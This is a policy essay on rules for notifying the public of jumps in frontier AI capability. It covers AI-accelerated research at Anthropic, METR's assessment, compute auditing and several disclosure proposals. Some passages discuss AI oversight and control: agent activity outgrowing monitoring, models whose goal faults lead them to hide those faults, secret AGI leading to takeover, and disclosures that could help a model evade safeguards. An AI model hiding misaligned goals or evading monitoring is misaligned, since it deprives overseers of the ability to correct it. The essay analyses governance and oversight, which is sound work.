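According to oaoage's summary of Kaplan's proposal, Anthropic will track its models' overall capability together with their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and other developers. Kaplan's argument is preliminary and rests on circumstantial evidence, as acknowledged in the post. There is not yet a reliable science of alignment to base firm limits on.

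Loss and a capability index would complement each other well in a notification rule. Loss could trigger a confidential report during pretraining, and an index score could trigger public notice once the company had tested the finished model. The loss trigger would have covered GPT-4.5, and the index would have covered o1 and o3. An increase in AI's contribution to research could require notice even if neither figure had moved much.

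All of these numbers come from inside the companies. OpenAI measured its loss on private code, and outsiders can't recalculate the AECI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor important measurements. Evaluators with that access could look at the loss on individual tokens and ask why a training mix or tokenizer had changed, the kind of auditing Larsen and colleagues consider necessary. The rule would still have to give them the right to report a crossing themselves, so that the company could not delay the notice by disputing the measurement.

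## Research speed-up inside Anthropic, measured from within

AI research acceleration measures how much faster AI research goes when AI does part of it. Pretraining loss, benchmark scores and time horizons describe a model, whereas this measure describes the work that produces the next one. A project whose research has sped up will probably reach its next large improvement sooner, so a deadline that once gave outsiders enough warning may no longer do so. For example, a company working at four times its usual pace would make eight months' worth of its usual progress during a 60-day notice period, instead of two.

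Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls METR's November estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was less definite. It warned that such an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance, and that public evidence depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

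### From AI's share of the work to faster progress

AI's share of research work, its speed-up of a single task, and its speed-up of overall progress can differ widely. Suppose a typical research project takes 20 days, and AI then takes over nearly all the coding and does it ten times as fast.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 10 days | 1 day |
| Planning and interpreting results | 4 days | 4 days |
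| Waiting for experiments to run | 6 days | 6 days |
| Total | 20 days | 11 days |

Coding is ten times as fast, but the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast. Progress in the company's models speeds up even less, because it also comes from training them with more compute. If better methods and more compute normally contribute equally, and AI speeds up only the development of methods, the models improve about 1.4 times as fast.

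Anthropic has published a real figure for code. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as they had before 2025, and cautioned that this overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, worked out what the figure would imply under a standard economic model:

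researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the speed-up is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this barely depends on how well extra code substitutes for the rest of a researcher's work. It depends more on whether the new code is as useful as the old. If AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, real output has risen only 4.4-fold, and the speed-up in one version of the model falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

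Research also needs computing power for experiments, so it speeds up less than the researchers do. To estimate the overall speed-up, Kwa raises the researcher speed-up to the power of 0.55, a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By this rule, research goes about 1.8 times as fast when researchers work 2.8 times as fast, and twice as fast when they work about 3.5 times as fast.

Cotra works in the opposite direction, from a doubling in how fast models improve to the faster research it would require. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of progress means that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If training compute still triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold that year, which would take three years at the normal rate of tripling annually.

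Cotra allows for a range of two to three times, and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding new methods. The labour speed-up then has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up is now about tenfold. This is like giving a researcher ten working days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many staff would not have the same effect, because people in a large team hold each other up.

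Most of the difference between 3.5 and ten arises because Kwa's figure is for doubling the speed of research, while Cotra's is for doubling the speed at which models improve.

### The measurements Anthropic published in September

Anthropic published three measurements of its own research on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. They cover how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company described its methods so that other developers could measure the same things.

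The measure of AI-led research distinguishes work where AI "collaborates" with people from work where "AI leads" by making more of the important decisions, such as which direction to take. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development.

This is much narrower than AI's total contribution. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). But Claude also speeds up research that people lead, so the overall gain could be much larger.

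*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. If that means Claude will lead more than 50% of the research, and its share rises steadily, the share will grow by about 8 percentage points a quarter. A trigger set at twice that rate would require public notice after a rise of about 15 points in one quarter.

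The oversight measurement covers the company's ability to monitor what AI agents do on its systems and to intervene. The company would report a decline in this ability. Agents now hand dozens of tasks to other agents, so their activity can outgrow the monitoring even if no model has improved. If people or monitoring software could check 95% of agents' actions in one quarter and only 80% in the next, the public would have good reason to know, but the notice should describe the change as a loss of control over the work rather than a jump in capability.

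Compute allocation is the division of computing power among research, customers and other uses. A jump would be a large shift towards research. Anthropic expects all three measurements to change if developers agree to slow down, so a trigger based on them would need to distinguish policy changes from changes in what AI can do.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed-up of overall progress directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records and held about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

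The records included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results. The table applies two possible rate triggers to the estimates.

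| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Trigger at 1.5× | Trigger at 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI before METR added recent internal models | 1.7 | fires | silent |
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | fires | silent |
| AECI, lowest alternative | 1.1 | silent | silent |
| AECI, highest alternative | 2.9 | fires | fires |
| AECI, models from all developers included | 1.4 | silent | silent |
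| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) | fires | borderline |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes mainly from varying the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A company that picked the assumption itself could therefore control whether it had to notify the public.

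METR offered two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which lowers the baseline for the comparison.

The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

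A faster pace alone does not show that AI is responsible. For example, the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite these limits, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is a weaker guide to whether AI can choose a promising research direction. That skill might become the bottleneck once experiments are easy to set up.

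### The gap between internal and public models

METR's report charted the AECI scores of Anthropic's internal and public models. It dated each internal model by the day most employees could use it, so the chart shows when a model could start to help with research. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could show one step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The newer internal models' scores make it more likely that the acceleration is lasting. In September, the public evidence suggested that a trigger for sustained acceleration would have raised a false alarm over Mythos Preview. The internal scores weaken that conclusion.

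In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to estimate how far the public was behind. Brinton compared the best internal model with the best publicly available one for each day from late February to late September 2026, and found an average gap of about 5 points. The gap rises to 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Anthropic withdrew its model Fable, and another way of counting gives 4.5.

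At the old pace of roughly 15 points a year, 5 points is about four months of progress. At 1.9 times that pace, it is about two months. The same gap in points can therefore mean a shorter lead in time as research speeds up, so a notice should give both the gap in points and the lead in time.

A rule could require a company to give notice once its best internal model has been at least 5 points ahead of its best public model for 30 days. Anthropic's gap averaged 5 points over those seven months, so this threshold would fall in the middle of its ordinary range, and error in the scores could decide many cases. A threshold of 8 points would produce fewer notices and be easier to defend.

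Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. If these specialists were surprised, the public had little chance of guessing the speed-up from released models.

### What the redactions left out

METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private. The withheld material included METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could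 show rivals how to go faster.

The public could learn that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, that this figure depended heavily on the method, and that outsiders who had seen more evidence still believed in a roughly twofold speed-up. They could not check the 80% figure or judge how soon a bottleneck might slow the research. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

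METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. This partly solves the problem, because readers know which conclusions they cannot verify and the company cannot present an edited report as complete. Regulators and legislators also know what to ask for, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. But the right does not give anyone else access to the evidence. Cotra had argued in September that developers and evaluators cannot build safety standards on opaque judgement, particularly while the science of losing control of AI is so undeveloped.

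Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The best argument for wider access is that more people could try to work out what the evidence shows.

Access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's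 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much depends on judgement

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the disclosure was about where the research is heading rather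 than about any single model.

METR's central figures don't establish whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. One requirement is progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the company's research. Measured against METR's baseline period, the AECI estimate of 1.9 is just below that level and METR's overall judgement of about two is at it. Both figures may also be too high because progress was slow before late 2025. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's findings that the company had crossed the threshold, but the figures are uncertain enough that the opposite conclusion is also reasonable.

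Basing the decision on expected progress gives an earlier warning, because measuring the actual rate of progress takes months of scores. It also gives the company more freedom to choose the date. A notification rule could allow a company to notify the public based on a forecast, but require notification once an outside evaluator's measurement passed a fixed ratio.

Staff surveys are a poor way to measure this speed-up. In a March survey, Anthropic employees' median estimate was that AI increased their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helped the company as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI. The article describes a speed-up of that size as very unlikely.

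By October the reported speed-up was about twelvefold. It came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but two uncertain figures can agree by chance. People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In an early-2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools were making them faster when their tasks took 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the trial is a good reason not to base a legal duty on a poll.

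The share of AI-led research depends on a definition that the company controls. Suppose Claude proposes 100 experiments and a researcher approves each after reading it for a minute. The company could report all 100 as AI-led, or none because a person made the final decision. It could also switch definitions just before the share reached a threshold. A rule should fix the definition, have an outside evaluator reclassify a random sample of projects, and require the company to report results under both the old and new definitions for a time after any change.

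A trigger that counts only AI's contribution can also leave out the effect of added compute. In Kwa's example, a company's computing power grows eightfold in two years while AI makes its researchers about 3.5 times as fast. Research would then go 5.1 times as fast, but AI's contribution would only just reach a factor of two. It makes more sense to base public notice on the total rate of progress and explain the likely causes in the notice.

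### Auditing how a company uses its compute

Anthropic argues that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, and records of its use are easier to inspect than a researcher's opinion. But it is harder to verify what the compute was used for than to verify the total. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) designed a system for verifying use in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They wanted to confirm that companies had moved compute away from making models more capable, but the same records could show a company moving compute into that work.

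Under their plan, a company logs every job on its chips, including who owns it, when it ran, how many chip-hours it took, and what code and data it used. Because chips differ in speed, the company converts the hours to a common unit. AI and human reviewers then decide whether each job contributes to capabilities, and the company estimates how much compute was idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimated error rate. An outside auditor checks them.

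In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, 64% of a company's compute goes to research on capabilities, 4% to other research, 19% to serving customers, and the rest to safeguards, idle chips and customer use that feeds back into training. If the company relabelled 10 points of its capabilities work as safety, it would report 54% for capabilities and 14% for other research, even though its researchers were doing the same work. The boundary is unclear even to an honest company, because a better method for monitoring models may also help to train them. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.

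They also want companies to publish descriptions of, for example, 30 projects that supposedly do not advance capabilities, chosen at random, weighted by compute. In the relabelling example, about 21 of the 30 would be mislabelled, so an auditor would notice immediately. Smaller deceptions are harder to find. If only 5% of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have about a 21% chance of including no mislabelled projects (0.95^30).

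Sampling the log cannot detect experiments that a company runs on computing power outside the system. Dean and Larsen list this, along with misclassification, among the attacks that worry them most. They conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

A 6% error may be small enough for a notification trigger to detect a large change, but not a modest one. Suppose the error is 6 percentage points and the true capabilities share stays at 64%. One report could give 58% and the next 70%, which would set off a trigger requiring a 10-point rise. If the company made the same mistake in both reports, the error would largely cancel out, so consistent classification matters more for this trigger than getting every case right.

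Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible to financial filings or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. They expect liability to lead chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully, though it would not stop a conspiracy that the leadership did not know about.

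## Proposals to announce what unreleased models can do

Researchers and companies developed most of the measures described so far to forecast progress, plan safeguards or slow development. Since 2024, a few proposals have come closer to a notification trigger by calling for companies to tell outsiders what their unreleased models can do. These proposals differ mainly in whom companies would tell and how much they would disclose.

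### Announcing a capability but not its method

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, disagreed about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. The following month they set out what they agreed on in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Under their first measure, a company would tell the public when it first observed that a model had reached a "novel and major capability", judged by the company's own safety plan. The company would disclose only that the model had the capability, not how it was achieved. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

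Ball and Kokotajlo argued that society can't decide AI policy democratically, as the leading companies all say it should, if even experts don't know what the companies are building. Their other measures would have companies publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, publish their safety cases (arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe), and protect whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection would also help enforce the first measure, since an employee could report a company that withheld a finding.

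The weak point of these proposals is their reliance on the company's own safety plan, because the company can change the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic rewrote its thresholds in February 2026 as its models approached one of them. It also did not treat Mythos Preview as crossing its threshold for automated AI research, so a duty tied to that threshold would not have required it to announce the jump in capability.

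Anonymity would also protect a company less than it seems. If four companies could plausibly have built the model, each rival could rule itself out, leaving three candidates, but outsiders would not know which company to question.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Kokotajlo went further in 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

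1. There is a good chance that someone will build AGI before 2030. The project's leaders will keep it secret for months while it automates their research, because they fear a public backlash, competitors and a shutdown.
2. Only a few dozen people will then be checking whether the AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their concerns to take seriously.
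3. Some faults in an AI's goals cause it to hide the fault. Hurried, largely automated research will probably produce at least a few of these, and even one could be catastrophic.
4. The most likely result is a superhuman AI with the wrong goals that the people in charge believe is safe.
5. Even if the AI is safe, those people will have unprecedented power and could use it to take over the government.

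Kokotajlo expects the project's leaders to tell the president, because the White House might shut the project down if it learned about it from a whistleblower. A president who already knew would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. On this view, telling only the executive branch could make the secrecy worse.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after 42 days of internal use. That does not fit a prediction of growing secrecy, but the announcement was voluntary and the model was not AGI. The third step is harder to test. If it is wrong, the fourth fails too, but the fifth still holds because people can abuse an AI that works as they intended.

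Kokotajlo would first have chief executives publicly promise not to train AGI in secret. Under a voluntary commitment or a government requirement, companies would then publish their best internal results on all important capability metrics once a model reached set scores on named benchmarks. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, publish a safety case for comment, and let employees criticise it publicly without approval. Kokotajlo is not confident in these particular proposals, but thinks they could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models.

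### Whether a notice would give away technical secrets

Publishing detailed scores could show competitors which research to pursue. Suppose a company's internal model gains 30 points on mathematics and 2 on everything else. Rivals could infer that the company had found a better way to train on problems with checkable answers and move staff to the same work. They could also use the result to persuade investors that such gains are possible.

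Giving researchers access to an unreleased model could reveal more than an announcement would, because a rival could train its own model on the answers. If each of 10,000 researchers could generate a million tokens a month, a rival that controlled 1% of the accounts could collect 100 million. Distillation needs far less text than pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens.

Kokotajlo replies that the Chinese government will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress, but the Soviet Union found out. He adds that safety arguments do little to help a rival build a model. This is a good reply to anyone who would keep the American public uninformed to keep a secret from Beijing, but it does not cover other American companies, which have no intelligence service, or developers who publish their models' weights. Even successful spying might reveal a jump in capabilities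 later than a public leaderboard would.

Ball and Kokotajlo's distinction between what a model can do and how it was made is more convincing. METR said that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold without publishing Anthropic's private evidence. A single index score with a range reveals little about how a company trained a model. The distinction works less well for a detailed set of scores, and not at all for access, since anyone given access to a model also gets its answers. A company could limit separate scores to areas where people can act on them. A warning about cybersecurity, for instance, gives software makers a reason to fix flaws sooner.

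Delay and tiered disclosure can protect much of the rest. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to public ones, then tell the public after a short delay. But a delay does more harm as research speeds up.

Tiered disclosure also depends on who decides what the public may see, as Anthropic's redactions of evidence from METR showed. A rule could list the items every public notice must include and let the company ask the regulator to withhold other items.

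The leakage objection is therefore strong against broad access and detailed leaderboards, but fairly weak against a short notice of a model's existence and capabilities. A separate concern is that such a notice would make rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to think it would, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway.

### Telling the home government

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers inform their home governments. The recommendations came from a two-day workshop of 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking, and the paper's authors include researchers at American and Chinese institutions. The rule suits an international group because no developer would have to report to a foreign state.

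The duty would apply once AI agents could rapidly improve (for example, within a year) to the point of being able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. This improvement would have to require little human help and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. By then, developers should "rapidly disclose" any potentially catastrophic risk from capabilities they developed through AI-accelerated research, including in models that only their own staff use.

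Clymer and colleagues want to reduce "adaptation lag", in which safeguards and laws fall behind capabilities. A government's ability to respond depends on how long it knows about a capability before malicious people get it. If others can copy or steal a capability nine months after a developer discovers it, and the developer reports it after four, the government has five months to prepare. If faster research halves the nine months and the developer still waits four, the government has about two weeks.

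The paper does not give a deadline in days, and describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". It also defines a lower threshold, which a company crosses when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. The paper attaches no duty to disclose to this threshold, although it would probably give an earlier warning. A company could estimate the lost productivity by having some teams work without agents for a few weeks.

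METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) recommended that US officials consider requiring reports of training runs and deployments above some scale, and that they measure how much leading developers rely on AI for research. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the framework would give the US government a closer look at this work. Such disclosures could reveal that a company's research had sped up before any of its models crossed a capability threshold.

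Kokotajlo worries about a small group of executives and officials knowing something the public does not, and a report to the home government does not address that.

### What to disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues focus on what a report should contain. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. They group their suggestions under four headings.

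| Heading | Examples | Main benefit | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks; differences from public models | Shows the pace of internal progress | Reveals research plans; may lead rivals to move compute into research |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human guidance | Shows how serious an accident could be | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism |
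| Safety measures | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it | Lets experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or the model, avoid safeguards |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access | Shows whether oversight is adequate | Discourages self-examination; lets companies point to worse rivals |

They consider most of the risks manageable. For example, a company could publish a rough summary of its compute use instead of chip-hours, and give the exact figures to a regulator or to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. It could also save effort by publishing redacted versions of the summaries that California and New York already require.

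If companies will not disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four items: how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safety measures apply to the internal models, which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. The first is close to a notice of a capability jump, and readers could use the other three to judge whether the jump should worry them.

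Some proponents prefer regular standalone reports to a section in a model's system card, because a card is published at release and may not cover continuing internal work. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them.

### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

A company that must announce what its tests find may prefer not to test. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledges this danger in its own proposal for developers to share more about training and unreleased models. Suppose a company thinks its newest model has a 60% chance of exceeding a threshold for public notice. Testing the model now could force an announcement during negotiations with investors, so the company may wait until release, when it can publish everything at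 once.

Companies still have their own reasons to test. They need scores to learn which training methods work, and METR pointed out in its 2025 submission that a dangerous capability may remain unsecured longer if the developer learns of it late. A reporting duty is therefore unlikely to stop companies from measuring general ability. It could more easily lead them to neglect tests that don't help them improve the model, or to put less effort into elicitation.

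Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep unfavourable findings about a company's governance confidential, which would make the company less wary of scrutiny. That does not work for a public trigger, because the public needs to hear the findings. A better remedy is to have outsiders run a fixed set of tests on fixed dates. The risk that a company will avoid scrutiny is greatest under a rule like Ball and Kokotajlo's, which takes effect only when the company itself observes something.

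### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators with access to a company's internal systems could run those tests. In October 2026, METR proposed ways to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. The same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff were receiving access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can see that material and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

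In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes how limited an outside assessment can be without such access. For a May report on four companies, METR had to send a questionnaire in which every question was obviously connected to misalignment. It could ask whether any model reasoned in a form other than English (all four companies said no), but it could not ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see all the information. When METR could consult more people, they raised many new considerations. An evaluator working under those rules could easily miss a jump in an ability that nobody had thought to ask about.

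GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating problems. The assessments would begin with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. With quarterly reports alone, a sudden jump in capability could go unreported for three months. If evaluators also had to escalate any gain above a fixed margin within 14 days, the assessments would provide a notification trigger that the company did not control.

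Readers would need to see the evidence each evaluator relied on as well as the conclusions, because two competent evaluators could interpret the same alignment test score differently. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a model's good score on such a test reflects safe behaviour or training that taught it to do well on the test.

### Closing the gap instead of announcing it

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. The release would then serve as the notice, and anyone could test the model. Brinton says the rule would not slow AI enough on its own but would preserve companies' revenue and the American lead over China.

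Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to either keep a model of Mythos Preview's class out of its research for 105 days, until general release, or release it while it could still find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. A company might also comply by releasing a model at a price that hardly anyone would pay. The rule would not reveal a strong model that a company kept for something other than AI research.

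*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and host evaluators. The law would also govern the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to keep AI from fully automating its own improvement. A speed limit could be a required wait between finishing a model and using it to help build the next one. With a 30-day wait and a 14-day deadline for notice, outsiders would have 16 days to respond before the model contributed to its successor. Without the wait, a company could use the model to help build its successor before anyone outside knew about the model.

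The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from 2026, would require the most disclosure. As Cotra explains, the United States and China would jointly regulate AI under "total research transparency". Anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, and run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would remain protected. Researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and motive to point out dangerous practices, could do so immediately.

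Plan A accepts the leakage that other proposals try to limit. Cotra would like to see it happen but calls it a "very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. One company could hardly adopt it alone. Even under Plan A, a brief announcement would be useful, since few people would find a jump in capabilities by searching through millions of records.

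| Proposal | What sets it off | Who hears | When | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, 2024 | Major new capability | Public | When the company first observes it | The fact, not the method |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Set benchmark scores | Public and 10,000 researchers | Once the model reaches them | Internal scores, access, safety case |
| Clymer and colleagues | Catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research | Home government | "Rapidly" | The risk |
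| Charnock and colleagues | Significant change in internal use | Public, with more for regulators and evaluators | At least every 90 days | Summary under four headings |
| GovAI | Continuous assessment | Public | At least quarterly | Evaluators' report |
| Brinton | Use in AI research | Everyone | Before that use | The model itself |
| Plan A | Nothing; disclosure is continuous | Everyone | Immediately | Almost all research |

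### A draft notice

Suppose a company finds a large jump on 1 February 2027. The law requires it to notify the regulator within 14 days and the public within 30, using a capability index that an outside body maintains. The company's models have been gaining 15 points a year on this index. The public notice, due by 3 March, could read:

> On 1 February the company's strongest internal model scored 157 on the capability index (range 154 to 160). Its best released model scores 148. At the company's usual pace, this gain would have taken about seven months. An independent evaluator repeated the test on 10 February and got 156. The model has improved most at software engineering and at finding security flaws. About 600 employees use it, mainly to write code and run experiments for AI research. Employees made the main advances behind the model, with substantial help from AI. Human experts review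 about 70% of the model's changes to the training system. Monitoring software looks for attempts to disable logs or gain extra permissions, and can suspend the model. The company has not set a release date. It has given the regulator further details that could help competitors or attackers.

The regulator's version, due by 15 February, contains the same facts and adds more detail.

| Subject | Left out of the public notice | In the regulator's version |
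|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores on individual benchmarks | All scores, with the prompts and tools the testers used |
| Training | Compute, pretraining loss and the source of the gain | Both figures, and whether the gain came mainly from pretraining or reinforcement learning |
| Security flaws | The flaws the model found | Affected products, and whether their makers know |
| Monitoring | Known weaknesses | Share of staged attacks the monitors missed, and planned repairs |
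| Human review | Which changes nobody reviews | A list of them, with reasons |
| Plans | The next training run | Expected start date and the model's role in it |

Both versions leave out the model's weights, its source code and the exact training recipe. The regulator does not need these to judge how urgent the matter is, and holding them would make its files much more attractive to thieves. Its staff could examine the training method at the company's offices if they later needed to.

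The public notice can be shorter than the regulator's version, but it should give the same estimate and range. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August report was more definite than the private one about whether research had sped up twofold. The evaluator who repeated the test should therefore read both versions before the company publishes the notice.

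## How rivals respond to an announcement: racing models and nuclear tests

Even if a notice leaves out the training method, rivals can learn from it that a competitor is ahead, and roughly by how much. They might respond by cutting corners to catch up, giving up or asking for talks. Formal models of technology races, the history of nuclear arms control and the events of late 2026 each offer some evidence about which response is most likely.

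### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

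A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ describes how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and little if they range from 0 to 10.

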